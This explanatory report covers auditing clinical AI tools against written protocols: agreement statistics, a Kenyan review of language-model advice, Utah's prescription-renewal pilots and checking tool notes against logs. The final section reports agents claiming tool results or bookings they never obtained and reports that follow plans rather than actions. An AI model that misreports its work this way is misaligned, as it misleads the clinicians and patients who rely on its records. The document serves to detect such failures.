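Two people who each approved 90% of requests at random would both approve 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree on 82% without reading a single record. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

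kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

So 91% agreement is only halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. This matters because the tool approved 45 of the 100 renewals that the physician rejected, as the table shows.

The same percentage agreement can give quite a different kappa when the answers are more varied. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted questions into six categories. They agreed on 92% of the questions, and kappa was 0.89 because, with six categories in use, chance agreement was only about 27%.

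Kappa is hard to interpret when failures are very rare. If two reviewers each reject 10 of 1,000 cases, but never the same ones, they agree on 98% of cases even though they disagree about every failure. Kappa is slightly below zero, which reflects that disagreement, but it depends on only 20 rejected cases and could change a lot in the next sample. Reviewers should publish the full table of counts. They can also have a second person read extra cases that one reviewer has rejected, provided they leave those cases out of the overall agreement figure.

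Two careful reviewers can agree and still miss what the record leaves out. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, point out that a review of past records tests whether the record is consistent with itself. If nobody wrote down that a patient had been fainting, a prescription renewal looks sound on paper. A physician could instead assess the same patient independently, but this costs much more. A hospital might do it for a few dozen patients to find out how much its records omit.

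### Settling disagreements and grading harm

When two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide. The Kenyan trial offers a good model, although its panel was judging treatment failures and not adherence. Two family physicians independently reviewed each reported event, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had used the tool. They discussed any disagreement, and a third physician decided if they could not settle it. (The failure rates were 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.)

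The adjudicator in an audit should also record why the reviewers disagreed. One may have overlooked a result. But if they interpreted a term such as "stable" differently, the protocol is ambiguous, and the hospital should rewrite the criterion before it reviews more cases.

The reviewers then grade each failure twice, once for the harm it could cause and once for the harm it did cause. The lisinopril run without a laboratory query, for example, did no harm but could have done a great deal. If reviewers grade only actual harm, a dangerous fault that has not yet harmed a patient will appear trivial. They should record separately whether the clinician acted on the advice.

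### The Kenyan review of 1,469 records

The fullest published review of a language model's advice to clinicians in routine care comes from the same clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined consultations from July to September 2024 at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, provided most of the care. They could press a button to send the patient's de-identified notes to GPT-4o, which had not been given the Kenyan guidelines, and receive several paragraphs of feedback on diagnosis, tests and treatment.

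The researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 consultations in which the clinician had asked for the fullest type of feedback, with each age group represented in proportion. They used 30 to train the reviewers and excluded one, which left 1,469. When a clinician used the tool more than once for a patient, the researchers assessed only the first response, so they did not assess 411 of the 1,880 responses from these consultations.

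Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed the records after attending a half-day workshop and passing a calibration exercise. They could consult the national guidelines. Most records had one reviewer, and a second physician independently reviewed a random 10%.

| Finding | Records | Share of 1,469 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice aligned with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% (98.4–99.5) |
| Fabricated or inaccurate content | 50 | 3.4% (2.5–4.5) |
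| Actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% (6.5–9.3) |
| Harmful recommendation reflected in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |

The clinic network's own quality team checked its follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient injured by the harmful advice. An injury treated elsewhere might not have appeared in those records.

Reviewers rated 99% of the responses as aligned with the guidelines, yet 7.8% were harmful. Both percentages are of all 1,469 records. Only 14 responses were not aligned, so even if all 14 were harmful, the other 101 harmful responses must have been rated as aligned. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites both figures in arguing that language models are not yet safe to make clinical decisions on their own, though it wrongly describes the study as prospective.

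The definitions explain much of this. "Aligned" combines the answers "yes" and "mostly", so a response with four good recommendations and one bad drug could count as aligned. The alignment question was also about the patient's management, whereas harm could come from the diagnosis, as when a response recommends the standard treatment for the wrong disease. Reviewers recorded 37 cases in which the model omitted a critical possible diagnosis and 17 in which its diagnosis was wrong.

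The "actively harmful" category is broader than it sounds, because it combines 37 major concerns with 78 minor ones. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37, although no reviewer read more than about 120 records (8% of the total), so that person was either unusually strict or had an unusual set of patients. The second readings could not settle much, because a random 10% of the records would contain only about four major concerns and one or two unaligned responses.

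A single question about overall alignment is therefore a poor way for a hospital to test safety. If reviewers of lisinopril renewals were asked only whether each response was "mostly" in line with the protocol, they might pass a renewal with three of the four checks. The Kenyan reviewers caught the harmful advice because their form had a separate question about harm.

Agweyu and colleagues were also concerned that clinicians followed bad advice more readily than good. The harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 58% of cases, while the tool fully or partly reduced a risk in only 22% of the 547 records where the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern. This comparison may be unfair to the clinicians, because when the tool endorsed an error already in the notes, a clinician who ignored the tool and changed nothing would still appear to have followed it.

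Those 547 records, 37% of the total, are also a reason not to read the 7.8% as harm the tool added to otherwise safe care. But the study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool made patients safer overall.

The study also included only 14 patients aged 60 or older. Reviewers found no harmful advice in this group, and the published table gives the 95% interval as 0% to 0%, which can't be right. The same table gives an interval of 77% to 100% for findings present in all 14 patients, so the interval for a finding present in none of them should be 0% to 23%. A hospital that wants to use AI to renew blood-pressure drugs for older patients would learn almost nothing from this group.

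### Using language models to read the charts

Slow manual chart review limits every audit described so far. American hospitals face the same problem when they report on SEP-1, a 63-step measure of whether staff gave patients with severe sepsis the required care on time. The University of California, San Diego, must report only 20 cases a month, about four months after discharge. Even if reviewers found no failures in 20 cases, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14%.

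Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, had a language model check every eligible case in two of the university's emergency departments at discharge. They ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three times on each case and took the majority answer. They randomly assigned 66 physicians to receive either quick feedback on their own cases or the usual late feedback on a few cases. Among 301 patients, care met the measure for 82.9% in the quick-feedback group and 70.1% in the other.

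The model agreed with expert reviewers on 92% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77 if it passed about the same share of cases as they did. This agreement may be somewhat overstated, because the paper does not describe the experts as blind to the model's answers, and the team improved the system during the study while checking its results. The model alone would have given a different verdict for about 24 of the 301 patients (8%), but in this study the experts made the final decision in each case.

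Most of the improvement came from one item, a large dose of intravenous fluid. Physicians may give less if they write down a reason, such as heart failure. Failures on this item fell from 13.2% to 1.7%, but the increase in patients who received the full dose was not statistically significant. Deaths and intensive care admissions also did not differ significantly. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that some physicians may have improved their notes rather than their treatment. An audit based only on notes can show improvement when only the notes have improved, whether a physician or a software tool writes them.

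Matheson and colleagues found a larger gap between models and people. They gave the records of 25 heart patients and 232 questions from a national registry to two Claude models, using Sonnet 4.6 for harder questions and Haiku 3.5 for easier ones. Two certified abstractors, whose job is to extract such answers from charts, agreed with each other about 98% of the time. The models matched the abstractors' agreed answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%, gave a wrong answer in 9%, and declined to answer in 1%. Newer models may do better. Two of the researchers work for the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.

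The models averaged 96% accuracy on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, but 62% on questions about when something happened. They got the date and time of arrival right only 20% of the time. These errors often arose because a triage note, an ambulance record and a bill can each give a different time. The models rarely declined to answer, even on the questions they usually got wrong.

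This is a particular problem for auditing adherence because many criteria depend on time, such as how recent blood results must be. A program should take those times from the audit log and the laboratory system. A language model is better suited to checking whether the notes mention a pregnancy, and the hospital should measure its accuracy on that question separately.

When a model reads every chart, there is no sampling error, but the model still makes mistakes, and its error rate doesn't fall as it reads more charts. These mistakes can outnumber the tool's real failures, as in the earlier example of the LLM judge.

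### Correcting the tool and auditing it again

When reviewers confirm a failure, they should search for other patients it may have affected. If the lisinopril tool renewed one prescription without a laboratory query, a program can search the log for every renewal that lacks one, and staff can contact those patients and arrange blood tests. The search can also provide an exact count of renewals with the fault that the sample revealed.

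The fix depends on the cause. If the laboratory system timed out and the tool carried on, the developer has to make the tool escalate when a query fails. If the model sometimes skips the query, ordinary code could run the query every time and block any renewal that lacks one.

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose three levels of response to falling accuracy: investigate, recalibrate the model, or return to the previous version. They have not tested the thresholds, but a hospital could adapt the levels for protocol adherence. For example, it might investigate an unexplained rise in failures and suspend a tool that breaches a hard stop.

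In Bern, an audit by Noori and colleagues led to a correction. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many alarms in their first hour as patients who stayed stable, so those alarms did little to help physicians tell the two groups apart. Physicians were also already at the bedside during that hour, so the unit stopped sending the alarms. A follow-up audit would need to check whether any patient deteriorated in that first hour without a physician noticing.

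For a re-audit, reviewers should first rerun the cases that failed and then draw a new random sample, because the fix may be too narrow to help in other cases. The new sample often has to be larger than people expect. If a correction cuts the failure rate from 4% to 2%, reviewers need about 1,140 cases from before the correction and another 1,140 from after it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 250 cases each time, they would expect ten failures and then five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

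Reviewers also need to work quickly, because the tool may change before they finish. The Kenyan consultations took place between July and September 2024, and Penda advertised for reviewers in January 2025. By late April, its clinics were enrolling patients in the trial of version 2.0, which gave advice automatically, without the clinician having to press a button. The review of the first version appeared in March 2026. A hospital that reviews 50 random cases a week can review 250 in five weeks, and can start a new count whenever the tool changes.

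## How has one regulator audited AI tools against written protocols?

Utah lets AI tools renew prescriptions and, in newer pilots, recommend treatment. The state has published the protocol for its first pilot, pass marks for several later ones, and some early results. These documents show how a regulator can audit a tool case by case, and how much the result depends on who reviews the cases and how they count agreement.

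Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that let a company test an AI product for up to 12 months while the state does not enforce certain rules. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, this is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The agreements affect only state rules, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

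### The Doctronic protocol

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs the first pilot. Its tool renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including lisinopril, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Doctronic wrote and proposed the protocol, and the agreement requires the company to follow it.

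The tool must first identify the patient and the requested drug. The patient verifies their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The tool checks that the name in the photograph matches the patient's and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a network that supplies patients' prescription histories. If the history shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the tool escalates the case to a physician.

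Next comes an assessment with eight parts:

| Part | What the tool has to find out |
|---|---|
| Medication | Exact name, dose, frequency and route |
| Indication | The condition the drug is for |
| Efficacy | Whether the drug is working |
| Safety | New side effects or a changed response |
| Interactions | Conflicts with other drugs and supplements |
| Clinical status | Changes in chronic conditions, new medical events, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests |
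| Allergies | Current allergies and new sensitivities |
| Symptoms | Symptoms related to the drug or the condition |

This protocol covers more than the four checks in the invented lisinopril protocol, but it is less exact. It does not specify which laboratory tests are appropriate, how recent they must be or what results are acceptable, and it does not require the tool to fetch a result. A patient who reports having a blood test last spring could satisfy the protocol even if the test found high potassium. A reviewer could therefore check whether the tool asked about tests, but not whether it applied a potassium limit.

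Some escalation triggers are also easier to test than others. The tool must hand a case to a physician if it falls outside guidelines, the information conflicts, the patient may have a complication from the drug, or clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". Conflicting information is easy to test, for instance with a bottle labelled 10 mg and a Surescripts record showing 20 mg, but the complexity trigger is hard to test because the protocol doesn't give the thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

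### What Doctronic has to record and report

Doctronic promises in the agreement that "every decision point in the AI system will be logged and available for review". The agreement does not list the fields to be logged or say how long the company must keep them. Depending on how Doctronic built the log, reviewers may not be able to tell whether the tool ran an interaction check or only reported running one. Doctronic also promises that an LLM judge will review every patient interaction, but the agreement sets no criteria for the judge and no limit on its error rate.

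Each month Doctronic has to send the Office:

- the number of requests the tool accepted and denied;
- how many of each a physician reviewed, with separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials;
- user complaints, and any observations from its physicians;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' names.

The company must also report any harm it learns about from a renewal. The separate agreement rates are a good requirement because a wrong approval can injure a patient, while an unnecessary denial usually causes a delay. But the company draws the sample and prepares the excerpts, so the Office needs access to the underlying logs to check them. The Office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it verifies the key figures and that state law requires it to audit participants.

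About three months after the launch, the Office published an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports and agreed with Doctronic to start with core safety measures and leave economic and public health outcomes until later. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk as no worse than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its tool and physicians disagreed. A third-party red team identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the Office concluded that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

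### From full review to sampling

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

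In phases one and two, the physicians assess whether the decision was appropriate, whether the medication history was accurate, how well the tool screened for interactions, and the quality of its symptom assessment and reasoning. Reviewers who score these separately can find a failed interaction check that a single agreement rate would hide when the renewal itself was acceptable.

The agreement requires physicians to review all the decisions in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check on a 10% sample. Reviewing every decision is a much stronger test. Finding no failures in 1,000 cases would limit the true failure rate to about 0.3%, while finding none in 100 would limit it only to about 3%.

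The Office has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. The pilot originally advanced after 250 cases in total. Now each medication group needs 250 prescriptions of its own, as well as the Office's approval. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the threshold as 250 per class as early as January, although the signed agreement counted the first 250 patients.)

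The new rule closes a serious gap. If anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, made up 2% of requests, the old rule could have let the tool start renewing them without prior review after physicians had seen about five cases. The new rule may also keep less common drugs in phase one for a long time. The formulary, the list of drugs the tool may renew, has at least nine classes, so if each is a separate group, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions to cover them all.

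The Office also removed two drugs from the formulary: butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

But the agreement still sets no numerical pass mark for Doctronic on any measure. The phase-one measures are the tool's approval rate, its agreement with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. The Office can refuse to let a group advance, but without a published standard, outsiders can't predict or check that decision.

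### The five-month results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The tool escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

If those last two percentages apply to all the escalated cases, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

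| | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Tool escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The physician agreed with the tool in 848 of 1,000 cases, or 85%. Cohen's kappa is about 0.61 if asking for more information counts as refusing the renewal and calling an escalation overly cautious counts as approving it. That is higher than the 0.5 in the previous section's example, even though raw agreement there was 91%.

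The state's data sheet also gives a higher figure, 97%, which is the share of the tool's renewal recommendations that at least one physician found appropriate based on the information the tool had gathered. A second physician read the case when the first did not approve the renewal and asked for more information.

This rule can only raise the score. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91 and questioned nine. The second physician read those nine and accepted about six, which brought the total to 97. Nobody reread the 91, so none of those acceptances could be reversed.

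Suppose the second physician had read all 100 and been exactly as strict as the first, accepting 91. Six of those would come from the nine disputed cases, so the other 85 would come from the cases the first physician accepted. The same tool would then score

- 97% if one physician's approval is enough;
- 91% if only the first physician counts;
- 85% if both must approve.

The Office reports in *Healthcare AI*, its undated slides for Utah's medical board, that clinicians agree with the tool as often as they agree with each other. That is plausible, since in this example the two physicians would agree on 88 of the 100 cases, close to the tool's 91. But to confirm it, a second physician would have to read a sample of the cases that the first accepted, without knowing what the first had decided.

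All these judgements came from Doctronic's own physicians, who have an interest in the pilot's success. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small, and without a count, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. The results are reasonable evidence that the tool usually makes the same decision a Doctronic physician would from the same information, but they don't show whether it completed all eight parts of the assessment.

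The tool may also change before physicians have reviewed enough cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations overly cautious. Patients would wait less, but the newly approved cases would be the ones the tool previously flagged as doubtful. The agreement should require the count of 250 to restart after such a change, but it does not.

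### The pass marks in later pilots

The second renewal pilot of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses a Legion Health tool that renews common antidepressants and other maintenance drugs for mental health conditions. The tool has hard stops for suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, and a patient's request for a human. According to the Office's summary of the terms, the tool must reach physician agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

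The Office uses different rules for what it calls care-pathway pilots, in which a tool assesses a new problem and recommends treatment. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every AI-generated prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. A pilot can apply to move to the next stage once it reaches at least 95% agreement and misses no hard stops "across hundreds of cases".

| Pilot | First stage | Pass mark | Later review |
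|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | A physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | None published; 250 prescriptions per medication group and the Office's approval | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | A physician reviews each request before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% of 250, then over 99% of 1,000 | All of the next 1,000 requests, then monthly random samples |
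| Care pathways | Two independent physicians approve each prescription | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Weekly reviews after the event, then at least 10% a month |

Legion's first pass mark is an agreement rate above 98%. Five disagreements out of 250 would give exactly 98%, so a tool can have at most four. A tool with four disagreements passes with 246 out of 250, or 98.4%. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 96.0% to 99.4%, so the tool's true agreement rate could easily be below the pass mark.

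A tool whose true rate is 97% would pass about 13% of the time, and one whose true rate is 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The second mark is more informative because it uses more cases. A tool that just passes, with 991 out of 1,000, has a true rate between about 98.3% and 99.5%. But by then the tool is already sending renewals to pharmacies without prior review.

Doctronic's five-month figures would fall short of Legion's first pass mark whether the Office used the first physician's approval rate of 91% or the 97% rate for approval by either physician. If the pass mark were 95%, Doctronic would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Doctronic, because its formulary is far broader than Legion's. But any agreement with a pass mark needs to define whose approval counts and what happens when physicians disagree.

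The care-pathway mark looks more lenient than Legion's, although starting a treatment usually carries more risk than continuing one. The choice of conditions may partly explain this. Nolla Health's tool treats mild to moderate acne in adults, using only topical drugs. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, called the condition comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The mark may also be stricter than it looks. If two physicians each independently agree with the tool 98% of the time, both will agree only about 96% of the time.

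The requirement to miss no hard stops is the better safeguard. Nolla's tool must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, who have severe acne, or who have known contraindications or organ impairment. A failure on one of these can't be averaged away. But the test is weak if it includes few such patients. If 300 cases include ten pregnant women and the tool stops all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of pregnant patients. The Office could fix this by requiring a minimum number of cases for each hard stop, with invented cases to make up any shortfall.

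The Office announced Nolla's pilot and two others on 5 October 2026. August AI's tool renews existing prescriptions for stable adults and starts with about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The tool compares each request with Surescripts and screens for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains.

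Expect Fitness, the third company, offers physical therapy for pelvic-floor problems. Its software assigns diagnosis codes from a patient's questionnaire and uses them to draft a home exercise plan. In the first phase, a licensed physical therapist reviews the plan. Reviewers should score the codes and the plans separately, because a plan that suits the wrong diagnosis would look sound to someone who read only the plan.

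### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending Doctronic's pilot pending further discussion. The Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the tool was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, consider side effects and new interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without that, it said, patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

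The Office and the licensing division replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggested changes. They invited the Board to look at the agreement and escalation rates as data came in.

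The reply fairly answers the call for immediate suspension, provided the physicians review each case properly. It is weaker against the Board's main argument, because the pilot is meant to find out whether that review can end. But the Board's argument is also limited, because clinicians in ordinary practice often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, as the Office points out elsewhere. A fair test would compare the tool with those clinicians on the same requests.

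In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) supported the Board's concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised related problems in March. Her criticisms appear in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She said there was little evidence of the tool's performance before launch, and no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. She also said that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, and that patients could lose the checkups physicians arrange when a prescription expires.

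The criticism of the earlier evidence is justified. Doctronic's proposal relies on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the tool's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also involves new problems, so the study could not show whether the tool handles prescription renewals properly, for example by noticing that a long-standing dose no longer suits a patient.

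The state has acted on several of Mello's points by publishing results, starting an outside evaluation and proposing changes to the liability terms. The Office's slides list her as a member of its healthcare advisory group. The loss of checkups is harder to fix, although the agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician.

### Can the tool see enough of the patient's record?

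In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Office considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her lisinopril, but it doesn't reliably show her potassium result, her blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The Office compared three options:

- *Option A* would allow a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
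- *Option B* would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- *Option C* would change nothing.

The Office recommended Option B. It argued that many renewals already happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. It also worried that Option A would shut out patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But Option A would exclude only those who could not or would not accept the free appointment.

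The Office conceded differences that weaken its comparison with emergency physicians, who also work without full records. Those physicians can examine the patient and usually prescribe for a short period, while Doctronic's tool manages chronic disease, where changes in laboratory results and blood pressure over time matter most.

Its main reply was that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the formulary in the signed agreement includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and clinicians normally order periodic blood tests for all three. In the same memorandum, the Office names metformin as a drug for which kidney results are relevant.

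Missing records also affect the agreement rate. If neither the tool nor the reviewing physician can see a high potassium result, both may approve the renewal, and the case counts as a success. To find such cases, an auditor could obtain the full records for a random sample of patients who consent, and have a physician judge the renewals again.

For some drugs the memorandum proposes much stricter rules:

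- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots, the tool would ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new interacting drugs, and recent or planned procedures. Any yes would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file.
- The tool could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone. Long-term prednisone users would have to see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that.
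- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

A reviewer can mark these rules yes or no, which is harder to do with the original protocol's reference to "appropriate" laboratory tests. But the rules are inconsistent, because the memorandum proposes no blood test for other diuretics in the formulary, such as furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide.

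The memorandum also recommends deleting the clause in Doctronic's terms that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting the cap on damages for claims over renewals. That cap was the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

The Office's public summaries don't make clear how many of these proposals now bind the company, so an auditor should work from the amended agreement. The slides for the Board list better record requirements, updated liability terms and clearer processes for certain drugs as enhancements to the pilot, but the FAQ lists only the new phase-two criteria and the removal of butalbital and flecainide as changes to the contract.

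### Independent review and the decision to continue

The Office has started an independent review of Doctronic's results. The review would be most useful if outside physicians had the tool's logs and read a random sample of renewals, including some that Doctronic's physicians had accepted. The Office describes a process closer to this for the care-pathway pilots, in which technical auditors and academic health organisations examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and stress-test the guardrails.

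The Board has also set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals before approval. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals as well.

Doctronic's first 12 months ran to October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the Office's FAQ allows up to two. The Office must decide whether the pilot continues, and it can keep a medication group in phase one if the evidence is insufficient.

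The Office must report to the Legislature before 30 November each year on its findings, the agreements in place and any laws it recommends. The report is public. To judge Doctronic's pilot from the report, legislators would need the number of prescriptions in each medication group, the first physician's agreement rate in each group, and the independent reviewers' verdicts on the same cases.

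## How can reviewers tell a check that was made from one only claimed?

A physician in one of the Utah pilots can judge whether a prescription renewal is appropriate, but she usually can't tell whether the tool ran the drug interaction check it reported. Anything a tool writes about its own work, including notes, citations and reasoning traces, is only a claim. To test that claim, a reviewer needs a record that the model did not write.

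### Comparing the note with the records

The reviewer lists every claim in the output that a step was done, identifies which event would prove each claim, and looks for that event in the records. The reviewer then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, much as in Zhao's method for auditing claims about agents.

Suppose that in Run B, the invented run without a laboratory query, the tool had written a fuller note: "Dose confirmed and unchanged. Kidney function reviewed. Patient advised to avoid potassium supplements."

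| Statement | Event that would prove it | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose confirmed | A query to the prescription record before the note | A query at 09:20:12, which returned 10 mg daily | Supported |
| Dose unchanged | No difference between the old and new prescriptions | Both are for 10 mg daily | Supported |
| Kidney function reviewed | A laboratory query for this patient that returned a result before the note | No query in either system's log, and no kidney result in the stored inputs | Contradicted |
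| Patient advised about supplements | A message to the patient with that advice | The hospital does not store messages to patients | Unverifiable |

A gap in the laboratory system's log at 09:20 would make the statement about kidney function unverifiable too. The hospital should report unverifiable statements separately and never count them as passes, because a vendor could otherwise improve its score by logging less.

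Reviewers need to split some statements into separate claims before checking them. In one example from *READY or Not* (2026), an agent auditing for kidney injury after a CT scan must establish the patient's earlier creatinine level (a measure of kidney function), find the time of the scan, examine the later results, check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and apply the standard criteria. A note that reads "no kidney injury" therefore contains at least five claims. "Kidney function reviewed" contains at least two: that the tool fetched a result and that it compared the result with the limits.

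Reviewers also have to check the details of the event, because a laboratory query proves nothing about this patient if the tool sent another patient's number. The query also has to come before the decision that relies on it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits whole diagnostic work-ups, rates each decision on the evidence available when the system made it and against the patient's documented final diagnosis.

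Agents sometimes report results from tools that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared the answers of 13 agents with logs from simulated tools, including a patient-record lookup and a drug-interaction checker. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. Much of this happened because, when a model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, the software around the model accepted the answer and never ran the tool. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but a hospital can ask its vendor whether the advisory tool's software has the same fault.

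Careful human reviewers can miss a check that was claimed but never made if they don't have the logs. Three people marked 100 of Gurram's runs using only a description of each task, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.88). Their majority verdict differed from a log-checking program's in 18 runs. On re-examination, the correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the human majority in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

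A false report can also lead to real actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), one agent told a user it had completed a flight booking, although it had not checked the page that would have confirmed this. It then put both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed. The lisinopril tool does something similar when it writes "kidney function reviewed" without having checked it and then sends a prescription to the pharmacy.

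Certain phrases can help a reviewer decide where to look first. The checklist in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) flags wording such as "as we determined earlier" when the record shows no such determination.

Checking the note against the log doesn't reveal everything the tool did or failed to do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' closing reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more likely its report was to resemble the plan rather than the work. If clinical tools behave similarly, a tool with the protocol in its prompt may write a note that follows the protocol closely even when its actions did not. Reviewers should therefore also go through the protocol and look in the log for an event matching each required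 step, whether or not the note mentions that step.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether a language model could do the comparison. On 99 claims, mostly ones that simple matching rules could not settle, the model accepted 66 as supported and a human coder accepted 36. They agreed on 55 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small, and a stronger one might do better.

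### Three tests for a citation

A tool may cite a guideline to show that it consulted one. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For a protocol, the last question is whether it applies to this patient and is in force.

Suppose the lisinopril tool cites "renewal protocol v3.1, section 2" for a rule that blood results may be up to 24 months old. The hospital has that document and section 2 contains the rule, so the citation passes the tests of existence and support. But the advice is wrong, because version 3.2 replaced v3.1 in July and cut the limit to 365 days.

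Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models to give references from memory on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and disease. Two experts checked all 300 references and found that 28.3% did not exist and 55.0%, including the invented ones, had at least one error. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

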